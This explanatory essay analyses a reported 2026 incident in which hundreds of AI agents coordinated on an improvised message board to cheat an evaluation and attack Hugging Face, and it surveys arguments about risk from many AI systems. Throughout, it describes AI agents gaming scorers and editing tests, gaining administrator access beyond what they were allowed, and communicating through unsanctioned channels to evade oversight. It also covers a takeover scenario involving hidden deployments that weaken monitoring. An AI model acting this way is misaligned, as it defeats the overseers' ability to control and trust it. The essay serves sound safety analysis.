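The drop in activity does not show that the attack needed its coordinators to continue. Many ordinary agents had stopped too, and the attack had turned up little about the scorer, so activity would probably have fallen anyway. To test how much the board depended on its eleven coordinators, someone would have to stop only them, or only eleven other agents.

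The agents remained organized after their original coordinators disappeared. Some continued the attack until Hugging Face shut them out on July 13. By then, CDA23 was coordinating work on another project and probably on what remained of the attack. Agents began using digital signatures, the board's most elaborate convention, that morning, more than a day after the original coordinators had disappeared. When their access stopped working, some of the remaining agents waited, and one posted that its line of work was dead.

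The board also outlasted the period under investigation. METR found signs that a later set of agents rediscovered it and adopted the signatures. According to OpenAI, on July 19 agents using a different internal model found material left by earlier agents and used it to regain access to one of OpenAI's own systems. As in SwarmWorld, what the agents had made remained useful after they were gone. The episode does not show that the later agents inherited a goal, because they probably had similar tasks, which would have given them their own reasons to use what they found.

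### How much of it was emergent

No prompt told the agents to form a group. Their instructions were to use only the specified flaw, and OpenAI intended them to work in isolation. Whether the behavior on the board was emergent therefore depends on how much of it came from dispositions the agents already had.

The test gave many of the agents the same problem, and about 95 percent of those in the attack ran on one internal research model. GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for most or all of the rest. A hundred copies of one model, each stuck on an impossible task, would probably all look for a way to cheat even if they had no contact with each other. The agents' agreement on this aim does not go beyond that baseline.

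Training also contributed to the agents' behavior. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident mainly to the internal model. The company's technical report says OpenAI trained this model for capabilities including persistence and "multiagent collaboration". OpenAI also trained the model while agents were already using an improvised message board. The earliest known message dates from May 12, when an agent in a training run could not reach a file it needed and left a note asking others to upload it. The next day, more agents found such notes and began to add their own.

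On July 6, OpenAI switched to a fresh copy of the service the agents had used, which erased the old messages. Agents were communicating again by the evening of July 8, about a day after the tests resumed. They could not have read the old messages, but a model's weights can carry a habit from one setting to the next if training has reinforced it. Neither METR's investigation nor the dates in OpenAI's account establish that this happened, though it would plausibly explain why the agents so quickly looked for each other and understood what they found.

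According to the newsletter Understanding AI, OpenAI researcher Noam Brown has said in interviews that the company's models sometimes train alongside other agents, with tools for messaging each other and encouragement to reach objectives together. Brown called this cooperation very difficult to train. Earlier reasoning models had learned to work alone, and messages from other agents disrupted their reasoning. The newsletter concludes that OpenAI's models did not develop their new behavior spontaneously.

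Training to collaborate seems to explain the agents' general willingness to cooperate, but not why PHASEONE[big] became a coordinator, why the first mailbox failed while a later one caught on, or why one agent's discovery drew in hundreds of others on July 11. Those events depended on who posted what, and when. Owners, holds and vetoes are familiar from human organizations, and the models had presumably read about them, so the agents did not have to invent their rules from scratch. Their interaction shaped which rules they used and how those rules spread.

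METR believes that agents using the board reached some milestones that a single agent could not have reached, even in a long run. This is almost true by definition for the experiments that required one agent's run to end while another agent read the result. For the other milestones, METR says it is hard to tell how much the coordination helped and how much it distracted the agents from their goals. The obvious control is the same number of agents without a board. Tens of thousands of agents took part in the tests and only about 1,200 found the main board, so OpenAI could compare agents that found it with agents that didn't, matching them for equally impossible tasks and equal budgets. METR could not make this comparison because its transcripts covered only agents involved in the board or the attack.

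An experiment could also separate the effects of training from those of interaction. Researchers would take versions of a model from before and after the collaborative training and give both the same tasks and the same opportunity to communicate. If only the later version formed a board, the disposition to do so would come from training. Probably only OpenAI could run this experiment, since it has restricted access to the internal model and METR was never able to query it.

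The most defensible reading for now is that the agents' aim and readiness to cooperate came from the test and their training, while much of their organization arose from contact with each other. Of the five signs of group agency, there is therefore better evidence here for division of labor and correction of members who deviate than for an aim that belongs to the group.

### Ten thousand agents on a mathematical problem

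In September 2026, OpenAI announced that 10,000 agents working together had taken a few days to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. This group was about eight times as large as the one on the message board, and OpenAI had chosen the problem and wanted the agents to collaborate. In its report on the July incident, OpenAI said that communication between agents is not inherently problematic, though it can create risk.

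The size of the group is weak evidence of how much cooperation contributed. Understanding AI quotes Brown as saying that he "wouldn't even attribute 10% of the credit to multi-agent". He credited the underlying model, which OpenAI had not released. He had no evidence that the problem required 10,000 agents. A thousand might have done nearly as well, but OpenAI had not tried because such runs are expensive.

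Other results suggest that large groups mainly save time. For Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic reported that most of the gain came from going from one agent to ten. A group of 100 did far better than groups of 10 or 30 when each had two hours, but the smaller groups caught up when they had longer. In a study from Microsoft Research and the University of California, Berkeley, however, teams did better on some tests than single agents that had plenty of time, and only a team completed one of the tasks. According to the newsletter, the question remains open because the study covers only a few examples.

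Economists describe the diminishing returns from adding workers with a parameter *λ*. In the usual formula, *N* workers get as much done in a given time as *N*^*λ* workers who never get in each other's way. The philosopher Toby Ord estimates that *λ* is between 0.5 and 0.7 for groups of GPT-5.6 Sol agents, similar to estimates for human teams. At those values, 10,000 agents would do the work of about 100 to 630, and 1,200 agents would do the work of about 35 to 140.

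These numbers are only illustrations, because most of the agents on the board and all of those on the mathematical problem ran on other models. The agents on the board also had to build their own means of communication, and they spent some of their effort on mailboxes, signatures and disputes over who could change what. A developer that wants its agents to cooperate can give them mailboxes, signatures and permissions at the start. With these tools, the same agents might have worked together better than they did in July.

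## What the evidence is taken to show about risk from many AI systems

The attack on Hugging Face brought a specialist question about groups of agents to a wide audience, and people have drawn incompatible lessons from the attack. Some conclude that many agents can come to act as one, so older warnings about a single misaligned AI now apply to groups. Others think the danger comes from the interaction between systems, whether or not a group has an aim. Sceptics answer that the collective behavior supports neither conclusion, because it is shallow or because developers trained it into the models.

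### Many agents acting as one

The view that a group can pose the classic danger rests on three premises:

1. An AI agent whose aims conflict with human interests has reason to resist correction and gain power, and a capable enough agent could cause a catastrophe by doing so.
2. Many separate agents can come to pursue a common aim together and change their methods when something blocks them.
3. Such a group has the same reasons to resist correction and gain power as a single agent with that aim.

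If all three are true, a group of agents could cause a catastrophe even if every member is too weak to do so alone. The July incident is mainly evidence about whether separate agents can come to share an aim.

Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, holds a version of this view. Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* quotes her as writing that the incident "feels like it's more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". The figure is her impression of how far the incident went toward a takeover, not the probability of one. She was comparing it with the cheating that researchers knew of six months earlier, when single agents edited tests so that they would pass. In her view, agents now acted in far greater numbers, were much more cooperative and deceptive, and pursued misaligned goals that were much more ambitious and longer-term.

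Cotra thinks another jump of this size could lead agents to maintain a deployment inside an AI company without the company's knowledge. She expects frontier agents will probably be capable of this in six months, which is a much weaker claim than predicting a takeover in that time. The hidden agents could then draw newer models into the group and weaken the company's monitoring. As the company delegated more work to AI, the agents might come to control how it develops later systems.

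A reported incident makes part of this path more plausible. According to an OpenAI report quoted by Platformer, agents gained full administrator access to one of the company's research clusters between July 13 and 19. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel points out that the public evidence does not rule out a hidden deployment after that, though he doubts there was one.

The least supported step in Cotra's path is the recruitment of newer models, which requires new members to adopt the group's aim even when it does not help them. The agents on the message board were trying to pass a test, and a newcomer with a different task would gain nothing by helping with that.

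Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, gives two reasons to expect more ambitious groups in future. Agents with ambitious goals need more help, so they should recruit others most often. And when a company deletes such groups, the most persistent ones survive. Anderson admits that the July evidence is mixed, because the group kept to the modest goal of passing its evaluation. The recruitment argument also has a gap, because agents with modest goals will look for help too if their tasks are impossible, as many were in July.

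In *Import AI 471*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) argues that humans are much worse than AI systems at coordinating, and worries that AI systems are also much faster. The message board's rapid growth supports the point about speed. The claim about skill is harder to reconcile with the bad games that groups of agents built in experiments at Anthropic, or with the days that agents on the board spent trying to deceive a check that didn't exist.

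### Hives and tribes

David Krueger, an AI safety researcher whose nonprofit advocates a moratorium on AI development, compares a group of agents to a bee colony. In CBS News' *What is an "AI swarm"*, he says bees work for the benefit of the hive and "may even be better viewed as having one single mind". The comparison explains how a group can divide its work without anyone in command.

The hive-mind comparison is less accurate about the members' goals. Worker bees rarely reproduce, so evolution has favored workers that serve the colony. OpenAI's agents each had their own task and expected a separate grade. Some took risks for the others, but at least one backed out to protect its own result, a conflict between individual and group that a single mind would not have faced.

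Michael Morris, who studies how groups form shared norms and trust, objects to the word "swarm". He argues in *I study tribal psychology and build AI agents for my business students* (2026) that the agents behaved like a tribe. Members of a swarm only react to their neighbors, whereas members of a tribe build up common knowledge, imitate their peers, emulate those with prestige, and maintain practices from the past. He sees this pattern in the board's rules, the agents' sacrifices for the group and their digital signatures.

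The records support imitation best, because some agents wrote that they were copying a practice they had seen. The evidence for prestige is weaker, since other agents had practical reasons to accept the main coordinator's assignments. A later set of agents may have adopted the signatures, but the board was less than a week old, so there was little history to continue.

Morris also says that these behaviors emerged spontaneously and in the same steps as in human evolution. The main model presumably had written examples and training in collaboration, which early humans lacked, so the similar sequence is weak evidence that the process was similar.

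Morris's distinction is still useful for defense. He notes that a swarm will follow a few compromised members even to its own harm, so an outsider can disrupt it from within. A group that checks who wrote a message and lets members veto a plan should be harder to mislead.

### The objection from copies of one model

Nearly all the agents in the attack were copies of one model, working for one company and facing the same scorer. One could therefore object that the incident shows one model misbehaving in hundreds of places, and is weak evidence of how agents with different designs, owners and tasks would behave.

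Evidence from more varied populations gives the objection some support. Price collusion broke down when a language-model seller faced an older kind of pricing program, and Moltbook's agents, which had many different owners, showed little sign of a common aim.

The objection narrows the conclusion but doesn't remove the danger. Cotra's scenario takes place inside an AI company, where many copies of the company's own model may work on the same code and infrastructure, so the agents are likely to be similar. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, list this similarity as an advantage AI groups have over human groups, since copies of one model have fewer differences to overcome. *When Models Identify as a Swarm* adds that reading the board may have led agents to think of themselves as parts of a collective, and that copies of one model probably influence each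 other more strongly in this way.

If the agents agree only because they share weights, it may not matter much whether they count as a group agent, since the older argument already covers a misaligned model that runs in a thousand places. Anderson describes a less familiar version of this risk, in which the model has no hidden long-term goal but misbehaves in particular circumstances. If something in a company's shared code file triggers the behavior, the many copies that read the file could all misbehave at about the same time. Tests showing that a model has no goal that persists across contexts would not rule this out. Anderson recommends monitoring agents with a different model, ideally from another family, because a copy of the same model could fail along with the agents it monitors.

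Unsanctioned cooperation has also appeared outside OpenAI's models. Anderson reports that in tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, instances of Anthropic's Mythos 5 coordinated across separate runs through public code repositories and used GitHub accounts that other agents had created. This is evidence that the cause is not specific to one developer, but these agents were again copies of one model.

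The evidence doesn't yet show agents from several developers, working for different owners, adopting a common aim that none of those owners wanted. *Understanding AI* raises the question of what happens when agents trained to collaborate meet unfamiliar agents on the open internet. The unfamiliar agents might trick them into working against their users, or the agents might persuade each other to pursue goals that no user would have chosen. An experiment could give agents from several developers different tasks and separate scorers, leave an unofficial communication channel open, and see whether the agents form a common project.

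### Harm without a common aim

AI agents increasingly work in the same environments as other agents. According to another argument for concern, agents that are safe individually can be harmful together, and some of these joint harms could be catastrophic. This argument does not depend on the group having goals.

Hammond and colleagues make the most systematic case that safe agents can be harmful together. They distinguish three kinds of failure:

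- **Miscoordination.** Agents with the same goal fail to work together.
- **Conflict.** Agents with different goals fail to cooperate.
- **Collusion.** Agents cooperate where people want them to compete, as in a market.

"Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI" excludes any risk that could arise in essentially the same way with one AI system, including the problem of aligning it. Its argument is therefore largely independent of the classic argument about a single misaligned system. Two agents could each serve their owner faithfully and still end up in a damaging conflict because their owners' interests clash. Only one of the paper's seven risk factors involves group-level goals, so most of the argument would hold even if no group of AI systems ever became an agent.

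The best-known example cited for this risk involves programs much simpler than language-model agents. On May 6, 2010, the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes, while trading volume rose to almost eight times its level at the same time the day before. Hammond and colleagues note that later research concluded high-speed trading programs did not cause the crash but contributed to it by exploiting temporary imbalances in the market. Each program was following its own strategy, and they could contribute to a crash without any of them being designed to do so.

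Dividing up a task can also defeat safeguards that work on single agents. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a hacking group had used Claude for espionage. According to Anderson, the hackers had Claude break the campaign into subtasks that looked harmless and give them to other Claude agents. The human attackers supplied the aim, so the agents were not acting on their own, but the case shows that checking each agent's work separately can miss the harm done by their combined work.

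Anderson also cites a result by Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond that a group of agents may not be corrigible (willing to accept correction from people) even when each agent in it is. The Cooperative AI Foundation published both Anderson's essay and the report by Hammond and colleagues, so they are not independent assessments.

Tomašev and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, apply the argument to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as a system that can do any task humans routinely do. They think AGI could first appear as a patchwork of more limited agents, whereas most safety research assumes it will arrive as one system that its developer can test before release. A patchwork could write a financial report by having one agent find news and company filings, another extract the figures, a third analyze the trends, and a fourth coordinate the work and write the summary. If enough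 such combinations formed across enough fields, the network could have general abilities that no single agent has.

The argument for expecting general capability to emerge from a group of agents is largely economic. The most capable model is too expensive for most tasks, so businesses will buy cheaper specialists and software that sends each job to the right one. The change could also be sudden if someone introduced a better way of coordinating existing agents. Nobody would have built or tested the resulting system as a whole, and people might not notice that it had become generally capable.

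The prediction has become less certain since December 2025. Tomašev and colleagues supported it by observing that most models could not handle software tasks that take a person three hours. METR has since estimated that Claude Mythos Preview can handle tasks that take a person at least 16 hours. If single models improve quickly enough, one may become general before any patchwork does. The cost argument would still apply, since even a general model might be too expensive for routine work.

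The paper also partly supports the view that many agents can act as one. Citing List and Pettit, it says that limited agents could form group agents with their own aims, much as people form companies. But it allows that agents might only trade with each other, in which case prices would coordinate them and no group would have an aim. The proposed safeguards are meant to cover both cases.

### Whether local harms can become catastrophic

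People could notice and stop most of the harms that researchers have observed so far. An operator can disconnect agents that flood a job queue, and a regulator can investigate inflated prices. Anderson cites a study by Papadopoulos and colleagues, which found that the spread of misaligned ideas between agents is currently easy to contain. Even in the 2010 crash, a temporary halt in trading helped, and the market recovered much of its loss the same day. A catastrophe would require harm that happens faster than people can respond, affects too many systems at once, or cannot be undone, so a long list of ways for agents to interact badly does not yet show that they could cause one.

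Speed is the easiest of these to document. Competition pushes trading firms to use programs that act much faster than the people supervising them, and other industries could face the same pressure. People who can intervene may also not do so. Hammond and colleagues describe an automated US missile defense system that shot down a British aircraft in 2003, killing both people on board. The system's operators had one minute to override it but trusted it.

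Shared models make simultaneous failure more likely. Suppose three companies can stand in for one another, and each has a 1 percent chance of failing in a given week. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail in the same week is

0.01³ = 0.000001

or one in a million. Now suppose that all three rely on agents running on the same model, and that in one week in a thousand some event triggers a flaw in that model and disables all of them. The chance of losing all three is then about one in a thousand, which is a thousand times higher. Hammond and colleagues raise this problem for financial markets, where a handful of models could make the decisions for a vast number of seemingly different agents.

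Schneier on Security's *Agentic AI Could Improve Everything or Cascade into Doom* describes a fictional 2028 in which a minor bug takes down a major internet provider. Agents at many companies automatically start servers at other cloud firms, and the surge contributes to days of chaos and hundreds of deaths. The story illustrates clearly how a backup could spread a failure, but because it is fictional, it is not evidence of how likely such a disaster is.

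Some commitments are also irreversible. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built a system to guarantee a nuclear launch if its leaders were incapacitated. Such a system deters an enemy because people cannot easily stop it, which also means a false alarm could be disastrous. Hammond and colleagues warn that AI agents could make such commitments easier, and that a few agents' commitments could set off others across a network.

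These cases make it conceivable that agents with no common goal could together cause a catastrophe, but they do not show how likely that is. The likelihood depends largely on whether people connect agents to weapons, power grids or banks without a reliable way to stop them.

Tomašev and colleagues propose several safeguards, including separate markets for agents with controlled connections to the outside world. Automatic circuit breakers would raise transaction costs or slow particular agents when activity looked dangerous, and would pause nearly everything in an emergency. The paper suggests that a network of agents might be easier to govern than a single AGI, because regulators can observe transactions more easily than they can interpret one system's internal reasoning.

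That advantage depends on knowing where the agents interact. OpenAI's agents left messages for each other in a package repository, a store of software components that nobody had intended as a channel between them, and a rule covering only official transactions would have missed them. Tomašev and colleagues expect advanced agents to stay just below any fixed threshold, so they recommend keeping the triggers secret. But a group that deliberately stays below a threshold is working around a safeguard, as one would expect of an agent with an aim. The reassurance that people can correct harmful interactions is weakest when the agents share something they want to protect.

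### Shallow or trained behavior

Sceptics combine several claims that need separate answers. One is that the technology is more ordinary than the language used to describe it suggests. Newport's *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?* first described a swarm as a way to keep prompts short, with one agent handing parts of its job to others. That description fits many coding products but not the July incident. On September 1, Newport added a correction saying that OpenAI had apparently run many hundreds of independent agents.

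Newport's stronger argument is that the agents' written reasoning should not persuade anyone that they were a unified, sentient being with malicious intent. Studies have found that models sometimes produce plausible explanations unrelated to how they reached an answer. Their training data also includes many stories about rogue AI, which they may draw on when a prompt mentions that they are AI systems.

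This is a good reason to doubt claims about motives, such as that an agent cared about the collective, but a much weaker reason to doubt claims about actions. The agents organized and carried out an attack, whether or not their reasoning text was reliable. Few of the serious arguments depend on sentience, and the essay *AI: the swarm is here* distinguishes collective cognition from collective consciousness.

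Other sceptics focus on language. *Stochastic Flocks and the Critical Problem of 'Useful' AI* (Salvaggio, 2026), written before the incident, describes interacting agents as a "stochastic flock". The phrase extends an older description of language models as "stochastic parrots", which reproduce likely patterns from their training text. The paper compares the flock to high-speed stock trading, in which programs that understand nothing about companies helped to deepen a trillion-dollar crash. The comparison shows that agents could cause harm even if they only reproduce likely patterns.

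In *The Linguistic Foundations of “Agents on the Loose”*, Powell accepts that agents find unintended channels, coordinate and conceal what they do, and he calls these competent strategies. He argues that the strategies follow from the openness of language and do not imply that the agents have intentions of their own. But he thinks developers cannot easily control such agents by decree. Newport wants companies to stop running these experiments and regulators to impose strict liability for the damage. Both object more to how others interpret the behavior than to the claim that it is dangerous.

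The sceptical view is strongest outside the incident, on Moltbook and in Project Sid, where the operators supplied part of what looked like the agents' own culture. Claims that agents invent societies need stronger evidence than either case provides.

### Cooperation that comes from training

Sceptics also argue that OpenAI trained the main model to persist and to work with other agents, so its cooperation was no surprise. This weakens the case that agents will form groups wherever they meet, but it does not make a trained group any less capable, and reliable cooperation may be more dangerous than accidental cooperation. War on the Rocks' *Humanity's Promethean Gap with AI* warns against anthropomorphizing the agents, but argues that the technical explanation is in some ways more troubling. A system that optimizes for a good evaluation can learn to conceal its shortcuts without malice or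 any wish to rebel.

Commercial incentives also favor this training, because customers want agents that can share large jobs. Anderson thinks companies are likely to do more of it, and that it could teach agents to abandon their own task when a group asks them to. Training agents to resist adversarial agents can also lead to bad behavior. After Anthropic trained Claude this way, Claude began to lie, threaten rivals and form illegal cartels in a test where models run competing businesses.

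According to Anderson, the behavior in that case disappeared when Anthropic left the relevant training out of Claude Opus 4.8. A developer that knows which training produced an unwanted behavior can change that training. This would be harder if agents learned to cooperate in secret because doing so helps with almost any difficult task. Anderson would find the July incident less worrying if training as subagents largely explained it. Comparing models from companies with different training methods could help show whether it does.

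Whatever its source, the habit is more dangerous if agents can keep communicating without permission. Staff at Redwood Research who did not take part in the investigation discuss how this could increase the risk of a takeover. They expect that AI companies will mostly succeed in improving security enough to prevent such lasting contact in the near term, but say the level of takeover risk depends on whether the companies succeed.
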